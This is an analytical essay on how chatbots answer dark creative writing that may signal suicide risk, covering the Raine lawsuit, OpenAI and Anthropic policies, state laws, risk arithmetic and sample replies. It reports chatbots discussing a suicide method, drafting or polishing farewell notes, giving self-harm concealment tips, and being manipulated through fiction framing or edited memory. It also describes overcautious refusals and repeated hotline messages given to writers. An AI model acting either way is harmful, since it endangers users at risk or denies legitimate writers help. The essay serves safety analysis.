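The case for an exemption assumes that few people who ask for dark fiction are at risk, but an exemption could raise that share. Suppose 1,000 adults a day ask a chatbot for help with dark fiction, and 20 of them are at risk. After the company announces that it no longer checks fiction, another 30 people at risk, who used to describe their feelings plainly, start attributing them to a character because they dislike seeing helpline messages. The share at risk rises from 2% to almost 5%, or 50 of 1,030 people. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many people would change what they write, but a company couldn't assume that the group would stay the same after the rule changed.

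A missed case can also end in death. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that as many as 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. Altman extrapolated this from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, scaled down by ChatGPT's share of the world's population. The 15,000 figure is reasonable, since the World Health Organization's figure of more than 720,000 suicides a year is about 14,000 a week. But it is much less certain that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the average rate, or that those who do have told ChatGPT about it.

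These objections are much stronger against hiding the helpline than against writing the verse. Eight more bars about snow give the man no new means of hurting himself, but a chatbot that writes them and offers nothing else could hurt him. A company can avoid that without refusing either of them if its chatbot writes the verse and keeps a route to help visible. Anthropic does something like this when it shows its banner beside fiction about suicide.

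The exception is a farewell addressed to a real person. Even if it rhymes, it may be part of preparing to die, so polishing it could do harm. Real names, a date or instructions about belongings would be reasons to stop and ask. The songwriter's four lines contain none of these.

Method detail should be treated differently because it works just as well outside the story, whoever asked for it. Readers can believe that a character has died without being given a procedure they could follow. A rule against supplying one wouldn't affect the songwriter. A few novelists would lose some realism. That loss matters, but it is small compared with the risk to someone who isn't writing a novel.

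### The Raine lawsuit

The best-known legal case about ChatGPT and suicide concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

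The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son over several months, discussed a method with him and helped him draft a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages, and the company did nothing. If that is right, a lower detection threshold alone wouldn't have protected him, because the system was already flagging his messages. An exemption for creative work would deliberately repeat this failure, because the chatbot would not act on a flag on the man's verse even when the classifier was correct.

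The complaint also alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions", and that this overrode a safeguard meant to direct suicidal users to crisis resources. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, still had a section of that name in March 2026. Its example is a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without first making the user justify the business. The songwriter would want the model to assume good intentions too, but the Raines blame that kind of assumption for part of what happened to their son.

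OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. Even on OpenAI's account, more than 100 referrals did not prevent his death, so a company whose chatbot writes the man's verse can't assume that showing him a phone number is enough.

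The rulings reported so far concern procedure, so both accounts remain claims. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The court also paused all 12 cases until they had a trial judge. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more lawsuits filed in October are expected to join the group.

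The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion by the plaintiffs that gives the ages of the people who died in five wrongful-death cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The list doesn't show whether creative writing played any part, but it suggests that failing to detect a real suicide risk is a danger for adults as well as children.

### Altman's two answers

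In September 2025, soon after the Raines sued, Altman gave two different answers about creative work. In an interview with Tucker Carlson, he suggested that ChatGPT should refuse suicide-related questions from people in fragile mental states "even if you're trying to write the story" or doing medical research. He said ChatGPT should tell them "we're just not going to answer".

Days later, on September 16, Altman set out different rules for adults and minors. By default, he wrote, the model shouldn't give instructions for suicide, but if an adult wants help with a fictional story that depicts a suicide, "the model should help with that request". ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, "even in a creative writing setting".

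The two answers differ most for an adult who is in danger and writes about it. Under the suggestion in the interview, ChatGPT would refuse him if it recognized that he was in danger. Under the September 16 policy, it would help him because he is an adult asking for help with creative writing. The later policy is easier to apply because a user can prove his age but not his fragility. However, it doesn't specify what else ChatGPT should offer him besides the text.

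Refusing everyone who seems fragile would also make the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the songwriter's lyric made her look fragile, she couldn't correct the false alarm by telling ChatGPT that it was a lyric, because a creative purpose makes no difference under that rule.

Pederson, a humanities professor at Boston University who has written about moral injury in literature, objects to Altman's policy for adults. In the newspaper commentary *Sam Altman's terrible reason for letting ChatGPT talk to teens about suicide*, he argues that someone whose first impulse is to ask ChatGPT about suicide probably shouldn't be writing a book on it. His objection might apply to a novelist who leaves the whole subject to ChatGPT, but not to the songwriter, who wrote the lines herself and is stuck for a rhyme.

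Pederson also argues that Altman uses "freedom" to mean deregulation, and that OpenAI's real aims are faster development and larger profits. He may be right about the company's motives, but adults have an interest in writing sad songs whether or not a company profits from it. His argument is stronger when he doubts that OpenAI can keep teenagers out of the adult version. The whole policy depends on telling teenagers from adults, and in his view similar efforts on social media have proved "woefully inadequate".

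### What OpenAI's rules ask of ChatGPT

OpenAI divides the rules in its Model Spec into hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. Tone is a default, so the songwriter should get a bleaker verse if she asks for one. She can't lift a hard rule by calling the request fiction. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives self-harm instructions as an example of a request where a user's freedom conflicts directly with preventing harm.

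That month the company also extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added examples of safe and empathetic replies to users who "express distress or ungrounded beliefs". When it updated the document in August 2026, it listed no change to the self-harm section. OpenAI doesn't explain in these notes whether a narrator's distress counts as the user's, and the songwriter's case depends on that question.

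The Model Spec also covers only the model, so it doesn't determine whether a helpline message appears beside her verse. The model might break the Spec's rules, too. OpenAI calls the document a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and says its current models don't fully meet it.

The rules for teenagers are stricter, though OpenAI's descriptions of them differ. Altman promised that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published three months later, is milder. It describes safeguards that guide the model to take "extra care" with suicide and self-harm, and commits to treating teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults. According to the release notes for the same update, ChatGPT should also refuse immersive roleplay involving self-harm. CDO Magazine reports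 that OpenAI's limits for teenagers still apply when a user frames a prompt as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational".

A 15-year-old might ask ChatGPT for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. Altman's rule, read literally, would stop it from discussing how the play ends. Under a rule of extra care, it could discuss the ending, leave out any detail of method, and watch for signs that she was no longer writing about the play. A teenager's original lyric is harder to judge, because the feelings in it are more likely to be her own than those in the play.

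Teenagers' lyrics arguably deserve more caution, because a 16-year-old may have less experience of bad moods that pass, and has adults around who are responsible for her. But a chatbot can be cautious without refusing to help. If she writes songs about feelings she hasn't mentioned to anyone, a chatbot that won't discuss those feelings may teach her to keep them out of her songs too. It would be safer to respond to the song, ask how she is, and encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts. OpenAI's December principles allow this, but Altman's original rule doesn't.

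### Adults mistaken for teenagers

The rules depend on age, so ChatGPT has to estimate it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* describes a system that uses signals such as when a person uses ChatGPT, the account's age, and the age entered at signup. If the system flags someone as a minor, ChatGPT blocks several kinds of content, including depictions of self-harm. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

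The songwriter is an adult, but the system might not classify her as one. OpenAI applies the teenage rules when the age estimate is uncertain or there is too little information. ChatGPT could then refuse her second verse because it was treating her as a 16-year-old, even if it hadn't flagged her as suicidal. She might not be able to tell from the reply alone whether the error was about her age or her suicide risk.

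OpenAI admits that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. An invented example shows how many adults even a fairly good system could affect. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and the system identifies 90% of them but also misplaces 5% of the adults:

> teenagers in the teenage version = 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000  
> adults in the teenage version = 900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000

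One in three users of the teenage version would be an adult. Another 10,000 teenagers would be using the adult version, where a story that depicts suicide is allowed. OpenAI could catch more of these teenagers by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then put more adults in the teenage version. It faces the same trade-off with the self-harm classifier.

An adult can correct this mistake by verifying her age. Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for an ID in some cases or countries, and called that a privacy compromise for adults but a worthy trade-off. Some writers will disagree, especially if they chose a chatbot for a song they weren't ready to show anyone. But an ID can at least correct an error about age, while a songwriter wrongly flagged as a suicide risk has no document that proves she is only writing a song.

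Verification wouldn't help with the man, because he would pass it easily. Age prediction can keep some teenagers away from dark material, but it can't distinguish between the two adults who send the same four lines.

### How the law shifts the balance

Two requirements in California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, could affect a song. An operator's protocol must refer users to crisis services, and it must also aim to prevent the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" for the user.

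Under the referral requirement, a company unsure whether the songwriter is speaking for herself can show her a helpline number and still write the verse. The content requirement is harder to reconcile with this approach, because it applies to what the chatbot writes whether or not the user is at risk. A second verse in which the narrator still doesn't want to wake could count as content about suicidal ideation, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to refuse the verse or make the narrator more hopeful.

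The statute has no exception for fiction, poetry or songs. It excludes some video game characters, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, so the exclusion wouldn't cover a chatbot that helps with a bleak story.

New York's law requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by a user, and to refer the user to crisis services when they detect it. It has no exception for creative work either, but its wording leaves more room for judgment. An operator could argue that reasonable detection includes considering the rest of the conversation, such as an hour spent discussing rhyme schemes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

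Neither law penalizes a false alarm. Most state laws on companion chatbots don't take effect until 2027, so courts have had little time to decide whether a narrator's words count as the user's.

The earlier cost rule shows how one-sided penalties could affect a company that considered only its own money. Suppose each missed referral costs it $1,000, the sum that users can claim per violation in California and Oregon. Suppose also that a subscriber is worth $240 a year, and that one unneeded referral in 100 makes a subscriber leave for a year. A false alarm then costs the company an average of $2.40:

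> threshold = 2.40 ÷ (2.40 + 1,000) ≈ 0.24%

The company would save money by showing a helpline to anyone with more than about a one-in-400 chance of being at risk. If only one missed referral in ten led to a claim, the threshold would rise to about 2.3%. Both figures leave out most of the harm to the man, which is far more than $1,000, and to the songwriter, who may be insulted without cancelling. A low threshold is still defensible for a banner. However, a company might apply the same reasoning to refusals, which also reduce its legal risk but harm the songwriter much more.

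Lawsuits by state governments add to the pressure. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix's list of alleged harms includes promoting, assisting with or "failing to discourage" violence and suicide, as well as bad medical and tax advice. It does not include oversensitive safeguards. Oregon sued in November, seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

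"Failing to discourage" suicide is a broad enough phrase that, if the man died after ChatGPT helped with his verse, a lawyer could apply it to a reply containing only the verse. It would be harder to apply to a reply that also asked whether the verse expressed his own feelings.

The main pressure to loosen these checks comes from customers. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says it trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition may protect novelists who pay for a subscription and can easily switch, but it will protect them less if every large chatbot company faces the same laws and responds with the same caution.

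From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A banner shown to the songwriter will count the same as one shown to the man, and operators won't have to estimate how many referrals went to people who were at risk.

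## How can a chatbot respond to dark creative work without assuming a crisis?

A chatbot that receives the songwriter's four lines can't tell whether she or the man sent them, so its reply has to be acceptable for both. This is easier than it sounds, because neither a bleak verse nor a plain question is likely to harm either of them. Most of the harm comes from guessing wrong and treating her as suicidal or him as fine.

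The three invented conversations below use the same lyric and differ only in what the user writes around it. Clinical advice or survey data supports some features of the better replies, and the other features rest on judgement.

### The lyric on its own

The songwriter pastes her lyric and asks for a second verse. The poor reply is the one she got in the first place, with sorrow at how much pain she is in, a helpline number and no verse. A better reply might be:

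> Leave the kettle, leave the light,  
> let the ploughs go round the hill.  
> Someone's singing half the night,  
> I'd have joined them. I lie still.
>
> I kept your rhyme scheme and dark tone. Is the narrator you, or someone you've invented? Knowing that would help me decide where a third verse should go.

She has asked for help with the writing and said nothing about herself, so the chatbot should start with the verse. In its September 2026 system prompt, Anthropic likewise tells Claude to try "to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed assuming best intentions and asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among its models' original defaults. These are general rules about conversation, and they don't settle how to respond to a lyric about not waking up.

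A human co-writer might well ask who the narrator is, and the question also gives the man a chance to say that he is writing about himself. But the question is honest only if the answer would change the third verse. Otherwise it is a risk check disguised as interest in the writing. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study resented safety language hidden in friendly paragraphs, and another wanted chatbots to "ask what somebody means" before refusing anything.

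A chatbot can do serious harm by answering before it knows why the user is asking. In Common Sense Media's *Claude*, a tester using a teenager's account asked how to hide scars, and Claude gave detailed techniques before asking whether the scars came from self-harm. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 also sometimes "assisted before it had established the user's intent" across several kinds of harmful request. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who described a more serious case in which a daughter had asked a chatbot to improve her suicide note so that it would hurt her family less.

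In all of these cases, the help itself was dangerous if the user was at risk. A chatbot can therefore answer first if its answer would be safe even for a user at risk. The verse about snow passes that test, but edits to a farewell note and details of a method don't. The test requires judgement, and it restricts songwriters. Whiteside wants chatbots to have hard stops on language that romanticizes suicide, such as "going home". Plenty of hymns use that image, and a songwriter might want it too, but when it's unclear who is asking, a chatbot has a reason to keep the narrator exhausted without making death sound like a comfort.

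### The same lyric after a bad month

Suppose the songwriter mentioned, ten minutes before pasting the lyric, that she'd had a rotten month, wasn't sleeping and kept cancelling on friends. A poor reply would tell her that she seems to be struggling with depression and feels there is no reason to wake up, then list five phone numbers. That reply names a diagnosis she never mentioned and treats her narrator's despair as her own. Anthropic's prompt rules out both, since Claude may not name a condition the user hasn't disclosed or reflect feelings in a way that amplifies them.

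A better reply gives her the verse and then adds:

> You mentioned a rotten month, and this song is about not wanting to wake up. Are you having any thoughts of suicide yourself? We can still come back to the song, whatever your answer is.

The bad month is about her and came up outside the song, so it justifies moving from a question about the narrator to one about the writer. *Depression and Suicidality in Multiple Sclerosis* gives clinicians similar advice, recommending "specific and direct questions", including about passive thoughts such as preferring not to be here. Charlie Waller Trust's *Talking about suicide*, a guide for college and university staff, also recommends naming suicide when someone is worried about a student. Both assume that the person asking is in the room, can watch the other's face and can follow up next week.

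The order also matters because holding back the verse until they answered would give both her and the man a reason to say no. Once they have the verse, a denial gains them nothing. People may answer more truthfully in that order, but that is a guess.

The chatbot should mention her month only briefly. Anthropic tells Claude not to recount or audit the conversation when it raises a concern, and a list of everything worrying she had typed would feel like surveillance.

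### What her answer is worth

If the songwriter says no, the chatbot should drop the subject and get on with the song, though her answer is weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier example, 5% of people who send such a verse are at risk. A bad month would raise that figure, but 5% will do for the arithmetic. Suppose that 78% of those at risk deny it when asked, as in the 2003 study of patients' final conversations, and that 2% of writers who are not at risk say yes because they are joking or misread the question.

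> risk after "no" = (0.05 × 0.78) ÷ (0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 4%  
> risk after "yes" = (0.05 × 0.22) ÷ (0.05 × 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 37%

A "no" barely lowers the risk, while a "yes" raises it about sevenfold. The cost rule's invented thresholds are 1% for a helpline banner and 17% for a far more intrusive response. Under those thresholds, the banner should stay on the screen after a "no", and the stronger response becomes reasonable only after a "yes". The 78% figure comes from patients who went on to die, so it may overstate how many people at risk would hide it from a chatbot. If only 30% did, the risk after a "no" would be about 1.6%, still above the threshold for the banner.

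The chatbot would learn little by asking her four more times. But *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes that patients may hide some or all of what they think and that suicidal thoughts can change rapidly, so her answer may no longer hold a few hours later. The chatbot should therefore ask again if it learns something new, such as that she has given away her guitar, but not just because she sends a fifth draft with the same last line.

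She might also say, "Sometimes, but I wouldn't do anything." That answer is a yes, though not an emergency. The chatbot could ask whether anyone else knows and mention the kind of safety plan that Claude's banner links to, while still fixing the rhyme. Anthropic's help page says the plan is best made when someone is "feeling a little steadier", which may be truer of her than of the man.

### "This is about me, tonight"

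In the third conversation, the user pastes the lyric and writes underneath, "This is about me, tonight." A poor reply supplies eight more bars with a helpline number at the bottom. Another poor reply is a refusal with a number and nothing else. A better one, for a user in the United States, might be:

> I'm glad you told me. I'm going to leave the song for a moment. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? If you are, please call or text 988 now, or call 911 if you might act on it. I'm a machine, so I can't come and sit with you. Who could? I can help you write to them.

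In that short sentence, the narrator has become the user, and the feeling now has a time. The songwriter could have typed it too, meaning only that she wrote the song about her own rotten evening. If the chatbot asks, she spends half a minute explaining that and goes back to her verse. But if the man typed it and the chatbot only gives him the eight bars, he could lose the last chance that anyone would ask.

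Whiteside would have a chatbot first work out whether the person is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. For an acute crisis, she suggests opening with "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes" and offering to connect the person to 988. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study said professionals judge urgency by asking about "plan, intent, means, access" and become more concerned with each yes. She also asks people to rate their intent from one to five.

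The man needs a phone number in the first reply, and the chatbot can ask the questions on that list while he has the number in front of him. This order is also a judgement, although it is hard to think of a case where waiting would help.

One of the questions is about means. Whiteside counts reducing access to a person's preferred method among the most effective ways to prevent suicide, but chatbots differ widely in how often they bring it up. Nepal and colleagues found that after their simulated user had declined help, 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies included such advice, compared with 29% of Claude Opus 5.5's and none of Grok 4.7's. Anthropic allows Claude to discuss the subject but not to name methods, so Claude could ask the man to put distance between himself and anything he might use.

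The same tests suggest that chatbots already react to timing, though weakly. When the simulated user expressed an intention to act, often that same day, chatbots kept up their referrals through an average of 4.3 refusals, compared with 3.0 when the user expressed only a wish to be dead. After a change of subject, they returned to the referral in 68% of conversations where the user intended to act, compared with 40% where the user only wished to be dead.

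### Which reply would people at risk choose?

The closest thing to a trial of these replies is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it.

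People's favourite reply acknowledges the user and then shows standard crisis resources. They preferred this to showing the resources immediately, which is why the better reply to the man begins with "I'm glad you told me". They were divided on connecting the user to a human at once, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

Participants at higher risk had a weaker preference for replies that offered resources or a handoff to a person. Varadarajan and colleagues compared the average rank of three such replies with the average rank of three that kept the conversation going. Participants with no recent suicidal thoughts ranked resources and handoffs 1.30 places higher. The gap was 0.54 places for those with suicidal thoughts and 0.07 for those with at least two markers of risk. This fits poorly with Whiteside's advice that a chatbot should steer people towards human contact more firmly as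 their distress rises.

The survey measured preferences rather than outcomes, and someone in a crisis may not want the thing that would keep them alive. Participants were also imagining the conversation, which involved a blunt disclosure rather than a lyric. The Dutch trial of tailored helpline messages randomly assigned people to different wording, but on a website rather than in a chat.

The survey gives some reason to ask the man whether anyone could sit with him. Participants who recalled an AI suggesting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis help, which 89% had received, had no detectable link with contacting a professional. These correlations rely on participants' memories, and suggesting a friend may work better for people who already have one to call.

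The user may refuse to contact anyone. A fifth of the participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what would follow if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, and nobody else could look after him if that participant was hospitalized. Repeating the phone number a third time does nothing about a fear like that, but asking about it might help. In Nepal and colleagues' study, chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but only 2% of those replies asked what was standing in the way. Courses that train laypeople to respond to suicidal friends teach them to work through such obstacles, though nobody has shown that this works when a chatbot does it.

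A chatbot also shouldn't offer itself as the alternative to a referral. In one conversation, after the simulated user turned down a referral, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply is kind, but it makes it easier for the user not to call anyone. Across the 17 chatbots, those that gave up on referrals sooner presented themselves as the user's support more often.

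### How teachers handle a disturbing poem

Creative-writing teachers have faced this problem for much longer. Virginia Tech's *Responding to Disturbing Creative Writing* (2007) came out four months after a student shot and killed 32 people on the campus. The English department had more reason than most to treat dark writing as a threat, but its guide begins with students' freedom of expression and tells instructors that they need not become "therapists or police officers", roles they have no training for. It also acknowledges that some writing raises questions about the author's mental state that an instructor may need to address.

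University of Oregon's *Disturbing Creative Writing* repeats that opening almost word for word, then lists questions for instructors to consider. ECU's *Concerns About Content in a Student's Writing* (2020), adapted from University of Michigan guidance, also lists questions and looks for many "yes" answers rather than one. Collin College's *Responding to Disturbing Writing* warns that what counts as disturbing "will differ from person to person". Since the colleges borrowed from one another, their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The guides also record what sensible people do rather than methods they have tested.

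Collin College lists "deep desperation" as a possible concern alongside outright threats, so the songwriter's verse would probably qualify. But a teacher who worries about it has her other poems from the term and can ask her to stay after class, while a chatbot has only the conversation and whatever memory the company allows.

A chatbot also shouldn't treat the writing itself as the problem. *The Poetic Wavelength* points to substantial evidence that poetry and creative writing can help people with mental-health problems, but *The poetics of vulnerability* cites a review that found no established way to assess those benefits. Expressive writing is better tested, but it has people write about traumatic events for 20 to 30 minutes without attention to literary form. So finishing the song may help the man, but a chatbot can't count on that as a treatment.

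### Cues that justify a stronger reply

Together, the teachers' and clinicians' questions and the three conversations suggest that a chatbot should watch for changes in what the user says. Darkness alone is a poor sign of a crisis because the writer is often aiming for it.

| What the chatbot notices | What it should do | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| The same bleak line in a fifth draft | Carry on | Judgement |
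| Trouble in the user's own life, mentioned outside the song | Write the verse, then ask directly about suicide | Clinical advice on asking |
| "Mara" turns into "I" when the user discusses the story | Ask whether this is still the character | Judgement |
| A goodbye to real people, or instructions about belongings | Stop and ask before editing a word | The case Whiteside described, and judgement |
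| A theme turns into a plan, a means or a time | Put the writing aside and deal with safety | Clinicians' questions about plan, intent, means and access |

When someone reports a worry about a Claude user, Anthropic's staff apply a similar standard, assessing the "specificity and imminency" of the risk. The row about Mara shows the weakest sign of risk and calls only for a question, because writers often slip into "I" when they talk about their characters.

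### Tone, and instructions that produce it

The replies above contain no bulleted list of hotlines. Anthropic tells Claude to drop formatting in emotional conversations because formatting makes them feel formal. It also tells Claude to keep disclaimers brief and avoid negative assumptions about people's judgement. Claude should assume the user is a capable adult unless it suspects they are a minor. OpenAI similarly made GPT-5.3 Instant less preachy.

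A chatbot can overdo warmth. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rate seven qualities in an AI's support, honesty about uncertainty and limits scored highest, at 4.46 out of 5. Warmth scored lowest, but still received 3.99.

A chatbot should also be honest when it declines part of a request, such as method detail for a novel. One of Tang and colleagues' participants liked the companion app Replika's apology that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic", because it didn't blame her. But that apology is false if the chatbot is following a fixed company rule. It could instead say "I leave out method detail, even in fiction", which is true and also avoids blaming the user.

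A developer of a songwriting app could put most of this into a few instructions:

When a user asks for help with dark lyrics or fiction, a chatbot should write what they asked for, keep its mood, and not tell them how they feel. If the words might describe the user's own feelings, the chatbot should ask about that once, after the requested writing, and accept the answer. It should ask again only if the user tells it something new. If the user mentions a plan, a means or a time, it should stop writing the piece and ask about their safety.

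Nobody has tested that wording, and small changes in a prompt can have unintended effects. A developer who would rather copy Anthropic's instructions can't copy all of them. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes only the core of Claude's prompt and adds unpublished sections depending on which features are switched on.

### Choices outside the reply

Some of the problem is better solved by the product than by the model's prose. Each of these choices spares the songwriter something, and each could fail the man:

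| Product choice | What it spares the songwriter | How it could fail the man | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice she can dismiss | A lecture inside the reply | He dismisses it too | Bring it back after a stronger sign |
| A cap on repeated messages | The same number with every draft | The cap applies on the night he needs help | Lift it when he says something new |
| A label when the model changes | Wondering why the style shifted | He rewords his message to get the old model back | Carry the concern over to whichever model replies |
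| A setting for creative work | Explaining herself every time | He switches it on | Let it change tone and questions only |
| A second check before an intrusive step | A frightened friend or parent | Delay | Show the helpline while the check runs |

The limits in the last column are proposals, not tested features. Claude's two-hour pause shows why the first is needed.

Support for limiting how often a chatbot repeats a crisis hotline comes mainly from users who were shown one repeatedly. A participant in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), who often talked to Gemini about depression, recalled that it "kept giving me the suicide hotline" even after being told that it wasn't needed. It is unknown how many times is too many, and Nepal and colleagues leave the question open even for users who have plainly said that they are suicidal. Giving the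 hotline once seems enough for a songwriter who has said that the text is a song.

Labelling a change of model is feasible. According to *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from the newsletter The Product Compass, Anthropic's classifiers sent about 5% of Fable 5 sessions to another model, and a notification showed the user which one had answered. Those switches mostly concern subjects such as security and biotechnology. A label on a self-harm switch would need more careful wording, such as "A different model wrote this reply", because "we moved you for your safety" would imply once again that the songwriter seemed unwell.

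The setting for creative work is the most tempting option and the riskiest. Claude already lets users save preferences and writing styles, so a novelist can explain once that she writes about grief. But Common Sense Media's testers got Claude to write a realistic suicide note by calling it fiction, and found that users could make its responses less cautious by editing what it had stored about them. Anthropic has since released newer Sonnet and Opus models, but the weakness is hard to remove as long as a chatbot has to take people at their word. A writer might also turn the setting on when she is well and forget about it by the time she is struggling. The setting could reasonably stop the chatbot from asking who the narrator is, but it shouldn't change how the chatbot replies to "This is about me, tonight."

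The easiest way to do the second check is to ask the user. In the example above, a "yes" raised the estimated risk from 5% to 37%, and rereading the same four lines could not have done that. Before alerting a parent or a friend, a company should normally get the user's answer or have a reviewer read the whole conversation. If the man doesn't answer, the company has to decide without his reply, and it can't wait long after a message that ends in "tonight".
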